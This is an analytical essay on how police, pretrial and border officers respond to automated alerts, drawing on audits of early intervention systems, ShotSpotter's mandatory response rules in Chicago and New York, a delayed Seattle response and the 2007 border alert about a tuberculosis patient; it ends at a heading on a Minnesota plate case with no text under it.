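At a murder trial in Albuquerque, New Mexico, a witness who had reviewed the records testified that the defendant, whom a court had released on a GPS monitor, had committed several violations before the killing, each of which produced an alert. The witness said the pretrial officer had reported none of them to the court and had not handled alerts as her training required, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Murder trial sheds lights on past failures of GPS monitoring*. The officers were working from home at the time because of the pandemic and shared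 a small number of mobile phones for tracking defendants.

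## Police supervisors and alerts about their own officers

Many police departments use early intervention systems, software that counts events in each officer's record, such as complaints and uses of force, and alerts a supervisor when the count is unusually high. The supervisor, usually a sergeant, reviews the record and decides whether to step in. Unlike a pretrial officer reading ankle-monitor alerts, the sergeant works with the person the alert is about and will probably continue to do so.

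Departments often require supervisors to write a review of each alert, including those that lead to no action. Researchers and auditors have read some of these reviews, so there is evidence about how supervisors handle this duty to explain their decisions.

### From incident counts to a memo

Russek and Fitzpatrick, of the University of Chicago Crime Lab, trace the wide use of these systems to 1981, when the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended one for every police department. The reasoning is that a small share of officers cause much of the misconduct, and that their records contain warning signs too ambiguous to justify discipline, such as unproven complaints. An early alert, which isn't supposed to be a punishment, lets a supervisor offer training or counselling before something serious happens.

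*Police Early Intervention Systems* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 243 US agencies that had an early intervention system in 2014. About nine in ten counted citizen complaints, nearly as many counted non-lethal force, and most counted vehicle damage and accidents. Some also counted missed court dates or sick days. The systems usually issued an alert when an officer reached a fixed number of events in a fixed period. For complaints, the most common threshold was three in twelve months, which 51 agencies used, but eight agencies required three in three months. The same record could therefore set off an alert at one agency but not at another.

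A fixed threshold takes no account of how busy an officer is. Someone who makes many arrests on a night shift will use force more often than someone at a quiet station, even if both behave equally well. Some departments therefore divide uses of force by arrests, or compare officers with colleagues doing similar work. According to Swatt, Uchida and Solomon (2018), in *LAPD's TEAMS II*, the Los Angeles system sends an alert when an officer's score is more than three standard deviations above the average for the officer's peer group. (The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores are spread.)

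In Los Angeles, the supervisor must tell the officer about the alert, review the officer's history for a pattern of risky behaviour and choose from a list of 13 outcomes. These range from "no action" to a formal misconduct complaint, with options such as training and a referral to psychologists in between. A patrol sergeant's choice then normally goes to a lieutenant, two captains and a bureau commander, any of whom can change it.

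Other agencies require less of their supervisors. Worden and colleagues found that about two-thirds had someone, most often the immediate supervisor, review an officer who crossed a threshold before deciding on an intervention. The interventions were similar across agencies. Nearly 90% offered counselling by the supervisor, and most also offered professional counselling, retraining in subjects such as driving or de-escalation, and transfers. A third did not monitor officers afterwards.

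### Ranking officers by predicted risk

Newer systems use machine learning instead of thresholds. A model finds combinations of past events that tended to come before trouble, then ranks every officer by estimated risk. In *Early Intervention Systems*, Helsby, Carton and colleagues (2018) describe one they developed for the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina. It uses up to 15 years of an officer's history, along with data on the neighbourhoods where the officer works. Officers who had answered calls about suicides or domestic violence were at higher risk, a pattern that a count of complaints would miss.

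The developers tested the model by using 2009 data to predict which officers would have an "adverse event" in 2010, meaning a complaint, use of force or crash that the department confirmed as a breach of policy. Compared with the department's old system, the model correctly flagged 12% more of the officers who went on to have one, and wrongly flagged 32% fewer officers. The old system, however, had done only slightly better than picking officers at random.

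Worden and colleagues doubt that the model predicts the right thing. An officer who meets more members of the public has more chances to break a rule, so a model can score well partly by finding busy officers. It may also overlook officers whose bad behaviour never leads to a confirmed breach, although early intervention was partly meant for them. Research in Chicago partly answers the concern about busy officers. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* reports that officers with very similar numbers of arrests and gun seizures can differ enormously in predicted risk of misconduct, but it also describes the accuracy of such predictions as far from perfect.

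In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, an administrator checks the highest-ranked 5% of officers at least once a month and decides which of them should produce an alert. A supervisor then reviews each alert, as under the older systems. Better prediction changes which officers supervisors review, but the system still depends on supervisors being willing to judge them.

### What 553 reviews led to

Gullion and Ingram (2024) have studied these judgements most closely so far. They examined 579 alerts issued between 2014 and 2020 about 256 officers (roughly 39% of the force) at a large police department in the south-western United States. They also examined the memos in which supervisors answered the alerts, and interviewed 21 supervisors. Officers triggered an alert if they had six uses of force, two internal complaints or 32 hours of unconfirmed sick leave within 90 days.

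Policy required the supervisor to look into the incidents, meet the officer, ask about stress at work or at home, and send a memo up the chain of command justifying any intervention. Supervisors decided that formal action, such as coaching, training or a referral, was necessary for 16 of 553 alerts (2.89%).

Supervisors also skipped some of the required steps. The memos on officers' first alerts in the period recorded a conversation with the officer in about 80% of cases and an explicit question about stress in about a third. Completing more of the steps made no detectable difference to whether the officer set off another alert. Nearly half of the officers did, and half of those did so within six months.

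The written review was probably a formality, but the study can't establish that reviews are useless, because nobody assigned thorough and brief reviews at random. If supervisors took more care over the officers who worried them most, those officers would have been more likely to set off another alert anyway, which would hide any benefit of the extra care. The study also provides almost no evidence about formal action, because 16 cases are too few to analyse.

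Whether an officer triggers a second alert is also an unreliable measure of success. An officer may trigger one because their conduct has not improved or because they still work a busy beat, and an officer who doesn't may have improved or may have moved to a desk job.

Simple before-and-after comparisons make interventions look better than they are. In New Orleans in the 1990s, 27 officers with high complaint counts took a four-day course, and their complaints fell from 100 in the two years before it to 34 in the two years after. But when a department picks officers just after an unusually bad spell, their complaints will usually fall whatever it does. Worden and colleagues found this pattern at three departments when they matched officers who had an intervention with similar officers who had not. Complaints and uses of force mostly fell in both groups, and no difference between the groups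 was statistically significant. Each group had only 11 to 28 officers, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

An earlier evaluation at a large agency in the north-east suggests that intervening with the wrong officers does some harm. The agency put 118 officers through a four-day course. Their complaints and uses of force fell no more than those of matched colleagues, but their arrests fell further. The public may have been better off without some of those arrests. But if officers learn to avoid alerts by doing less police work, a department's numbers can improve even though its officers behave no better.

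The south-western department's rules also gave supervisors little reason to intervene. A supervisor who chose a formal intervention had to monitor the officer's progress and report on it to the division commander, while a memo recommending no action usually ended the matter. Acting on an alert therefore created more work than explaining inaction, although a duty to explain inaction normally leads people to act on more alerts. A memo that identifies a problem is also evidence that the city knew about it, which may matter if someone later sues the city for disregarding known misconduct.

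### Five signatures in Los Angeles

Los Angeles required more people to approve each review, with similar results. For its *Review of the Department's Early Warning System* (2014), the Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, which oversees the police department from outside, examined all 748 alerts that the department completed between November 2012 and February 2013.

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
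|---|---|---|
| No action | 524 | 70.0% |
| Informal meeting | 168 | 22.5% |
| Someone had already acted before the alert | 32 | 4.3% |
| A formally documented step | 24 | 3.2% |

One of the 24 documented steps was a commendation. If every alert went through the usual five levels of review for patrol officers, the department's managers made about 3,700 checks in four months to produce those 24 steps. The inspector general concluded that the system took up a lot of staff time and predicted little.

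In Los Angeles, supervisors choose "no action" when they have found no pattern of behaviour that poses a potential risk. The 524 alerts marked "no action" therefore all have the same reason on file. A reviewer can't tell from it whether the sergeant spent an hour or a minute on the officer's history.

The inspector general also checked the past alerts of 40 officers whom the department had fired between July 2011 and June 2013. Thirteen had set off no alerts in the previous five years and 17 had set off one. The fired officers averaged 1.25 alerts each over the five years. At the rate of the four months under review, the department's roughly 10,000 officers would have averaged about 1.1 over the same length of time. On this rough comparison, alerts did little to predict which officers would be fired. The test is harsh, because a department can fire someone over a single act that no count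 of earlier incidents would predict, but it is still relevant because the system was supposed to find officers in trouble.

The department said it shared some of the concerns and had already asked outside researchers for an evaluation. Swatt and colleagues assembled data on patrol officers' scores and alert thresholds, which lets researchers compare officers just above a threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike apart from the alert, so the comparison is a reasonable substitute for random assignment. According to Worden and colleagues, the evaluators detected no effect on use of force or complaints in the first four months or so after an alert, but over about a year, use of force fell slightly and complaints rose slightly. Because most alerts led to no action, these results reflect the effect of an alert and its paperwork, and provide little evidence about what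 training or counselling would have done.

*Archived OIG Reports*, the inspector general's list of past work, includes no further review of the system between October 2020 and July 2026.

### "No pattern" in Austin

Austin's system, the Guidance Advisory Program, began in 2006 and by 2010 counted only uses of force, internal affairs complaints and sick leave. Six uses of force in a year set off an alert, or nine for officers working downtown. The city auditor examined the program in July 2021. Bingamon (2021) reported in *APD's Early Warning System for Reckless and Aggressive Officers Is Broken* that supervisors identified no issue to address in 93% of a random sample of 60 of their memos from the previous five years. In the other 7%, about four memos, the supervisor chose to talk informally with the officer. No memo in the sample led to a formal action plan or a referral to the department's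 support services, according to KUT's *Austin Police Flag Officers Who Need Extra Training*.

The auditors also read memos about five of the officers with the most alerts in 2020. None mentioned the officer's earlier alerts. One officer had set off alerts in three consecutive quarters, with a total of 45 uses of force, and the supervisor saw "no patterns or trends" of concern. The total may count some incidents more than once, because the department ran the system every quarter against a threshold that covered a year, but the officer was still far above the threshold. Each use of force may have been justified on its own. The supervisor's job after an alert was to assess whether so many together pointed to a problem, and a supervisor who leaves out the previous alerts hasn't done that.

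Supervisors told the auditors that the alerts gave them no new information because they already reviewed uses of force and complaints as they happened. Officers saw the program as disciplinary and resented having no way to appeal. Training was rare. In the few cases where a supervisor made a plan for an officer, nobody tracked whether the officer completed it.

The software's author had left the city and nobody could repair the script, so one officer compiled the figures by hand alongside other duties. The system missed about a third of the officers it should have identified in 2020. A memo requirement doesn't help with those officers, because no supervisor received an alert about them to explain.

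Joseph Chacon, the interim police chief, accepted the findings and called the program "pretty broken", Community Impact (2021) reported. He denied that supervisors were identifying officers who needed help and then failing to help them. He said the program supplied raw data and could not detect patterns. He also said the department could not fix the problems immediately, according to Austin Monitor's *Council members seek better system to help troubled officers* (2021). He planned to scale the program back for now, and hoped to have a replacement that tracked 30 or more kinds of data by the 2023 financial year.

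Mackenzie Kelly, a city council member, called the problem found by the audit a data issue and said officers were still being held accountable. Kathy Mitchell, of the reform group Just Liberty, drew the opposite conclusion. She said supervisors did not intervene because they did not agree that officers needed intervention, and that new technology would not change this.

### Alerts that reached the wrong people, or nobody

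Some departments have failed to get alerts to their supervisors. In King County, Washington, the sheriff's system looked back only 90 days, too short to pick up slow changes in behaviour. Commanding officers handled alerts inconsistently, and some key supervisors did not receive them, according to King County's *Early Intervention System* (2017). The county had paid more than $21 million over five years in legal claims about the actions of sheriff's staff. The auditors made nine recommendations, including consistent procedures for answering alerts and a more direct role for front-line supervisors. The county's undated tally lists three as in progress, six as open and none as complete.

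Minneapolis police barely had a working early intervention system. The police chief, Janee Harteau, asked the US Justice Department to assess how the city's police handled misconduct, and it released a draft report in 2014. MPR News' *DOJ audit finds Minneapolis police lag in spotting bad officer conduct* reported that Steve Rickman, a senior adviser on the assessment, called the system "essentially ineffective" and said it was not automated and produced no systematic findings. The final report described too little staff support for the system, minimal training and too few interventions to choose from. Researchers had evaluated an earlier Minneapolis system favourably in 2000, but the city had let it lapse.

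### Busy officers or lenient supervisors

The low rates of action have two main explanations. The thresholds may flag hard-working officers who have done nothing wrong, in which case supervisors are right to close the alerts, or supervisors may be unwilling to judge people they work with. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right, because the usual test of whether an alert was correct is the supervisor's own conclusion. A lenient supervisor therefore makes an accurate system look full of false alerts. With an ankle monitor, by contrast, someone can check whether the wearer really left home.

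Evidence from Phoenix supports the first explanation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) used records of more than 2,000 officers from 2016 to 2020 rather than supervisors' opinions of the alerts. None of the department's indicators and thresholds had a predictive validity above 4%, and problem behaviour did not drop significantly after the department introduced the system.

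Over nearly three years, a Denver board of managers, supervisors, officers, union officials and one member of the public reviewed 232 cases in which officers had reached the city's alert thresholds. It decided that no action was needed in 118 cases and required a formal improvement plan in two, or fewer than 1%. The board was hardly independent of the police, but most of its members would not have been the officer's own sergeant, and it still rarely required formal plans.

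Los Angeles is harder to explain by workload alone, because its system already compared officers with their peers and measured force and complaints against stops and arrests. But peer comparison can flag officers by chance when the events are rare. Suppose 3,000 equally well-behaved officers average 0.1 complaints each over some period, and the complaints fall on them at random. The standard deviation is about 0.32 and the threshold about 1.05, so a second complaint triggers an alert. About 14 of the 3,000 officers would receive one by chance alone. The Los Angeles system had 15 types of alert, each of which could flag officers by chance.

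The main evidence for the second explanation is the quality of the reviews. A weak threshold might justify closing an alert, but it doesn't explain why the Austin memos left out previous alerts. At the south-western department, longer-serving supervisors were less likely to meet the officer or ask about stress, which suggests that the effort put into a review depended partly on the supervisor. Most of the police staff whom Worden and colleagues interviewed thought that an officer's own sergeant was best placed to tell a real problem from the ordinary results of police work, but others thought that sergeants would protect their officers.

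Both explanations are probably true, and each problem makes the other worse. Sergeants who see alerts about one good officer after another learn to expect no problems, and then write the same memo about the officer with 45 uses of force. Weak thresholds seem to better explain why so many alerts are closed, but they are a poor excuse for reviews that ignore the officer's history.

A department could use records it already has to test whether the problem lies in the alert thresholds or in the supervisors' reviews. It could remove the names from a sample of closed alerts and give the files, with body-camera footage, to trained reviewers from another city. If the reviewers also found nothing in nearly all of the files, the thresholds would be at fault. If they saw a pattern in a third of the files, the supervisors would need to explain why they had found nothing.

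Another test would be to compare the later conduct of officers whose alerts supervisors had closed with that of colleagues who had similar assignments and arrest numbers but no alerts. If the officers with closed alerts committed serious misconduct more often, that would mean supervisors had dismissed useful warnings. The measure of misconduct would have to include lawsuits or independent reviews of footage, because confirmed complaints also depend on police judging other police.

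The most direct test would be for a department to send each new alert at random to either the officer's own sergeant or a supervisor in another division, with the same file and form in either case. A large difference in how often the two groups of supervisors intervened would show how much the working relationship matters. Following the officers for two years would then show which group had been right.

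## Gunshot alerts that officers are required to answer

Some cities require police to send a car to every alert from ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that detects gunfire. Patrol officers there cannot close an alert with a memo, as a sergeant can with an alert about a colleague. Mandatory response takes the decision away from the officer and leaves no inaction to explain, so it looks like the simplest way to prevent ignored alerts, but the hours officers spend on these alerts come out of other work.

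### How a bang becomes a police call

ShotSpotter's sensors sit on buildings and lamp posts. When several of them pick up a bang, software calculates where it came from using the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor, and an algorithm judges whether it was gunfire. A reviewer at the company, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In June 2023, alerts reached New York's police an average of 43 seconds after the sound, and the first officers arrived 3 minutes and 50 seconds later, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

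The reviewer can overrule the algorithm. In one Chicago case, the algorithm rated a noise as a firework with 98% confidence, and an employee relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors relied heavily on the resulting alert to accuse Michael Williams of shooting a passenger in his car. He spent eleven months in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Joh takes these facts from an Associated Press investigation, which the company disputed.

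Chicago had sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts. Confirmed alerts appeared on officers' phones and on analysts' screens in district support centres. An analyst reported the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which gave it an event number and dispatched a car. A 2017 police order required an immediate dispatch, with the same priority as a gun crime in progress, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers had to search within 25 metres of the alert's location for victims, witnesses and evidence, and then report an outcome.

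The Minneapolis Police Department's similar rule, *7-323.02* (2007), orders officers to respond to gunshot alerts immediately. It also forbids them to clear the call as unfounded, or as firecrackers, unless they find direct evidence that the sound was not gunfire. If they do, they must add remarks to the record and inform the dispatcher.

This duty to explain applies to officers who reject an alert after answering it. It is reasonable because an empty street does not prove that nobody fired a gun. However, according to the policy, the system learns from experience and needs accurate feedback. Officers will rarely find direct evidence of a firework, so many false alerts will remain on record as possible gunfire.

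### Chicago's 50,176 responses

The Chicago inspector general examined every alert that led to a dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| Non-criminal case report | 287 | 0.6% |
| Miscellaneous, with no case report | 36,039 | 71.8% |
| No outcome recorded | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The gun-related crimes included 242 homicides and 1,131 aggravated batteries with a handgun. Police would have learned of some of them anyway from 911 calls.

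Officers recorded stopping someone after 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The true number of stops was higher, because some officers filed their reports under a different event number. The inspector general read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but whose event numbers matched no alert, and 13 referred to a specific alert in the text.

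The order ensured that officers went to the scene, but they often left no clear record of what they found. One record in six had no outcome, and officers closed 29,480 alerts with a catch-all code for "other police service". The inspector general concluded that responses rarely produced evidence of a gun crime, and that the records might be too poor to show whether the system was worth having.

### What an unconfirmed alert means

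Of the 940 gunshot alerts that New York's police answered in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 to be unfounded (5%). They classed the other 771 (82%) as unconfirmed, meaning that officers found no evidence either way. In the eight months that the comptroller's auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. Officers spent about 427 hours in June on alerts they did not confirm as shootings, or twice that if two officers went to each.

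The city's contract measured something else. It required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, and calculated the score as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed).

False alerts do not lower this score and can raise it. In January 2022 the company sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 20 shootings, for a score of 84%. If it had sent another 100 alerts, all of them false, the score would have risen to 91% and met the target.

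SoundThinking (2024) called the audit "gravely flawed" and argued that a lack of evidence does not show that an alert was false. Revolvers do not eject casings, and casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay in the car. Victims and witnesses leave or refuse to talk to the police. The company also supplied recordings from cases that officers could not confirm, and said the gunfire in them was obvious.

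The company is right on this point. Based on the June figures, the share of alerts that were real could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every unconfirmed alert was real. The recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but the company selected the recordings, so they cannot be used to estimate how many. The company's advertised accuracy of 97% does not settle the question either, because it relies on feedback from police departments, which often cannot tell whether an alert was real.

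The company's argument that most gunfire goes unreported should also be treated with caution. According to a widely cited estimate, only about 12% of gunfire in Washington, DC, leads to a 911 call. But the researchers counted gunfire using ShotSpotter's own detections, so the estimate cannot be evidence that those detections are correct.

The decision to send a car, though, depends on both the precision of the alerts and whether a response would prevent enough harm to justify the resources it uses. An alert to a real gunshot is correct even if the shot hit nobody and left no trace, but an officer who arrives four minutes later may have little to do. The low rate of confirmed shootings is therefore a better measure of the visits' usefulness than of the microphones' accuracy, although it leaves out any reassurance or deterrence that a police car provides.

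Officers' visits matter most when nobody else reported the shooting. In New York, 33 of the 122 shootings confirmed in June had no matching 911 call, or about one such shooting for every 28 alerts. This probably understates the system's contribution, because a 911 call counts as confirmation, so shootings without one are harder to confirm. Hecke (2026) noted in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* that Chicago officers went to the scene of a murder in August 2024 only because of an alert.

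Alerts can also save time when somebody does call. New York officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than the scene of a 911 report of outdoor gunfire, and the police department noted that this difference excludes the time a witness takes to place the call. Cook and Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that the median police response in Durham, North Carolina, was 1.2 minutes faster during a year-long trial.

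### The 911 calls that waited

Chicago sent officers to about 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day. Each investigation took around 20 minutes and, in later data, involved an average of 3.35 officers, so the alerts took up about 75 hours of officers' time daily, or roughly 12 officer hours for each response that found evidence of a gun crime. That seems a reasonable use of time if the evidence is a wounded person, but the figure doesn't include the effect on other people who needed the police.

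Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, estimated how the system affected responses to 911 calls in Chicago, which switched it on in one district after another between January 2017 and May 2018. They compared the change in response times after each district's sensors went live with the change over the same period in districts without the system. They looked mainly at Priority 1 calls, which concern immediate threats to life or property.

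After the sensors went live, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an available officer for these calls, an increase of 23%. Officers arrived nearly two minutes later, an increase of 13%. They were also about 8 or 9% less likely to arrest someone, and 14% less likely in cases of domestic battery. Response times also rose for Priority 2 calls, but the evidence of delay for routine calls was weaker.

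The city began with the most violent districts rather than choosing the order at random, and opened the new district support centres at around the same time, so something other than the alerts could have slowed the police. But the delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if the alerts were taking up officers' time. The estimate for dispatch is more reliable than the one for arrival, because about 45% of the arrival times were missing.

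Mandatory response caused delays because an alert had the same priority as an emergency 911 call, and the same officers handled both. If the only officers available in a district were already searching for shell casings, a woman reporting an assault by her husband had to wait. The log would record a prompt response to the alert, as the rule required. The people who wrote the rule had set the priority in advance for every shift, so no officer decided that her call mattered less, and nobody had to justify the choice to her.

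A less rigid rule could let a dispatcher hold an alert while an urgent 911 call was waiting, as long as the dispatcher recorded the reason. Alerts with a matching 911 call would probably go first, since two independent reports are better evidence than one. Dispatchers might then neglect the shootings that nobody phones in, which are the main reason for having the system. A city that tried this would need to check what officers found when they eventually responded to the delayed alerts.

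### Old alerts as a reason to stop someone

Mandatory response covers new alerts, but Joh points out that Chicago officers also used past alerts to help justify stops. The city's inspector general sampled 72 stop reports. In ten of them, officers who were not responding to a particular alert cited the general frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in the area as part of the reason for a stop or pat-down. If the sample was typical of the 1,366 unmatched reports it came from, there were about 190 such stops in 17 months.

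In one of the ten stops, a man crossing the street swore at officers and raised his middle finger. They noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket and suspected a gun because of "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, in which a man had run from officers and thrown a gun onto a roof.

Joh notes that neither the company nor the police department planned for officers to use alerts to judge a place suspicious. No directive told officers how many alerts made a place suspicious, or over what period, so each officer decided alone. US courts already let police count a "high crime area" towards the reasonable suspicion they need for a stop, often with little proof. Citing ShotSpotter makes the same hunch look more technical. Joh regards this as an ordinary problem of police discretion, which supervisors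 and lawmakers can address without expertise in acoustics.

False alerts also do harm that the hours in New York's audit don't measure. An alert that leads officers to an empty street still adds to the neighbourhood's total, even if nobody fired a gun. If officers then treat that total as evidence, they may search residents because fireworks set off alerts on earlier nights. A department could prevent this by requiring any officer who cites past alerts to list them with their outcomes. In Chicago, those lists would often have shown that officers found nothing.

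### Chicago since the shutdown

Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised to cancel Chicago's contract, and it ended on 22 September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that officers then reached the most urgent calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish the cause. The objection is fair, and other changes probably contributed, since the improvement is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the system. Still, both studies found that officers responded more slowly when the system was in use.

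The evidence on whether the system saves lives is less clear. Criminologist Eric Piza and his team compared Chicago districts that had the system with similar areas that did not, and found no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings. He argues in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the research supports the cancellation.

A November 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research used data on more than 41,000 shooting victims to compare those on either side of the borders between districts with and without ShotSpotter sensors. Hecke (2026) reported in *Study* that victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference that would amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year.

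The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that standard methods would need about 87 years of data to settle the matter. They argue that the city should not wait for certainty. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing even one death a year would outweigh the cost. They estimated a 70% to 99.6% chance that the benefits exceeded the costs. The higher figure assumes that the system did not cause more shootings.

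Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. An effect can be real and still too small to detect, and 49 deaths would be about 7% of the 692 fatal shootings in Chicago in 2020, which other studies could easily miss. But a full comparison would also have to include officers' time, which is not part of the $9 million contract price, and the harm to people whose 911 calls waited longer, which a study of shooting victims cannot measure.

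In October 2026, Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson announced a test of a new gunshot detection system in six districts (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). In a non-binding referendum on 3 November, 72% of voters supported bringing the technology back (Focal News, *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot*, 2026). The city has since changed its plan for the test (CBS News, *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*).

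Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on 18 November the council set a 30-day limit for the city's head of procurement, who must either sign a contract for a new system by then or tell council members why there isn't one. In early December Chicago still had no citywide replacement. For 911 callers, the new contract will matter less than whether the city again requires an immediate response to every alert.

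### "En route" in Seattle

A top-priority call does not guarantee a prompt response. At 1:26 a.m. on 18 December 2022, someone called 911 to report a gunshot at a Seattle nightclub. Security guards then called to say they had seen a muzzle flash and a bleeding man running away. The officers' locations were recorded automatically, but no gunshot detector was involved.

Betts (2023) described the incident in *Closed Case Summary*. Betts directed the city's Office of Police Accountability, which investigates complaints against officers. Two officers, one of them training a student, were at the police union's building, about a mile from the club. The dispatch log listed them as en route at 1:27, but GPS data showed that their cars stayed at the building until 1:49. They reached the club a minute or two later, drove around the area, and cleared the call at 1:54 with the remark "Everything looked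 fine. No one flagged us down." At 2:11 a hospital reported a patient with a gunshot wound, who had been shot in the arm outside the club.

One officer said that 17 years on patrol had taught him to judge how urgent a call was. The people involved were leaving, and in his experience such calls usually had no victim. People dismiss alerts through the same reasoning from past experience, which isn't foolish in general, but he applied it to a call with several witnesses and a report of blood. He had also told the dispatcher to send no other units, so nobody else went while he stayed where he was. The second officer could not remember why they had delayed. He said he would usually respond to such a call by doing this: "drop the meal, drop the report, and go".

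Betts accepted that officers need breaks and some discretion over which calls to answer first, but found a delay of more than 20 minutes unacceptable. He upheld allegations against both officers of failing to take appropriate action and of unprofessional conduct. Each officer received a one-day (nine-hour) suspension; the proposed penalty was one to three days.

The location log made the delay easy to prove, but the investigation began only after an anonymous complaint 100 days after the shooting. The department kept radio recordings for 90 days, so investigators recovered the audio only because a camera in another police car had picked it up. The dispatch and GPS records had contradicted each other since the night of the call. A routine comparison of the two could have flagged any car that was "en route" but had not moved for five minutes, in time to send another.

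## Database, number-plate and face matches that officers must judge

On 24 May 2007, a US border inspector at Champlain, New York, let Andrew Speaker into the country despite an on-screen instruction to detain him. Speaker, a lawyer from Atlanta, was returning from Europe. Health officials thought at the time that he had extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, according to CIDRAP News' *House panel sees CDC errors in case of traveling TB patient* (2007).

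The inspector had received an alert that matched a traveller to a stored record. Police receive similar alerts when a camera reads a number plate that is on a list of stolen cars, or when software finds that a face resembles a photograph of a suspect. The operator has to judge whether the record belongs to this person or car, and whether its information is correct. At Champlain the alert was about the right man, and the inspector dismissed it. In other cases, officers have acted on matches to the wrong car or the wrong person.

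### Seven seconds at Champlain

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had asked for the alert two days earlier. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that inspects travellers entering the country, put it in a database that inspectors use at every border crossing. According to *The XDR Tuberculosis Incident* (2009), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a June 2007 hearing, whoever met Speaker was to put a mask on him, isolate him, in a well-ventilated room if possible, and contact a CDC doctor. A second alert covered his wife, who was travelling with him.

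The committee's timeline records the encounter to the second.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:17:17 | The couple arrive by car, and a plate reader mistakes their Ohio plate for a Pennsylvania one |
| 6:17:27 | The inspector corrects the plate |
| 6:17:28 | He scans the wife's passport, and an alert says that she is travelling with a man who has drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| 6:17:55 | He clears the alert |
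| 6:18:34 | He types in Speaker's name, and a second alert appears |
| 6:18:41 | He clears that one too |

The inspector spent 27 seconds on the first alert and seven on the second. Ralph Basham, the head of Customs and Border Protection, told the committee that the inspector had apparently decided that the information was inaccurate and that Speaker didn't look sick. CBS News' *Inspector Ignored Warning On TB Patient* gives a slightly different account from officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. They said the inspector had explained that he was no doctor, but that Speaker seemed perfectly healthy and he had thought the warning was "discretionary".

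Speaker's healthy appearance was a poor reason to let him through, because people with tuberculosis can look well. The inspector only had to send the couple to secondary inspection, where officers examine travellers more closely, and he didn't need to make a medical judgement to do that.

His belief that the warning was discretionary is easier to understand because the software let him clear both alerts without asking anyone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the case. Its *Tuberculosis Public Health Incidents* reports that public health alerts had looked the same as other alerts, and that the instructions for handling a sick traveller were not prominent. Basham, however, told the committee that a lack of tools or training could not account for the failure, which he called inexcusable.

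The inspector had 18 years' experience and was about two hours into his shift. The agency took him off border duty and put him on administrative leave while it investigated. The Los Angeles Times' *Agent in TB case retires* (2007) reported that he retired before the investigation ended. He had explained himself to his employer, but the public heard his reasons only from other officials.

The Department of Homeland Security understated its own failings when it told Congress that the case had "a single point of failure". GAO's *Border Security* (2007) found broader weaknesses in the inspection of travellers at the country's ports of entry. At the hearing, a congressman also brought up an internal training video that showed officers waving people across the border, and a senior official confirmed that the agency had made a video about inspections that needed to improve.

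### Who may clear a match

From 5 June 2007, officers could no longer clear an exact match, in which the traveller's name, date of birth and passport number all agree with the record. They had to send the traveller to secondary inspection, and supervisors would receive the same warning. According to GAO, when a traveller matches a public health alert, the software now sends the match to a terminal for a supervisor to review. An officer can override the alert only after the traveller has passed secondary inspection.

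This is a stronger safeguard than a duty to explain. The Champlain inspector had reasons for his decision, and he could have typed them into a box and let Speaker through just as quickly. Under the new rule, at least one other person would have had to make the same mistake for Speaker to get through.

Basham warned Congress against turning officers into "robots". He pointed to an inspector who had stopped a man with explosives in his car in 1999 because something seemed wrong, although no alert had named him. His example is a good argument for letting officers stop people without an alert, which the new rule still allows. The rule removes only an officer's power to let through someone whose identity matches the record exactly. Few of those travellers will be the wrong person, so the rule should cause few needless delays. For less certain matches, the agency planned to make officers enter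 a reason code whenever they decided a traveller was not the person in the record.

However, a supervisor cannot review an alert that never appears. In the same spring, a Mexican man with tuberculosis crossed into the United States 21 times in about six weeks after the CDC had asked border officials to look for him. The details in his medical records did not match those on his visa, so the search found nothing. GAO recommended that the border agency study whether to search on more variations of a person's details. Border officials said that wider searches could produce more false matches and longer queues. Both concerns are reasonable, and the agency could have measured the extra false matches by testing the wider search on past crossings.

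### A lost plate in Minnesota

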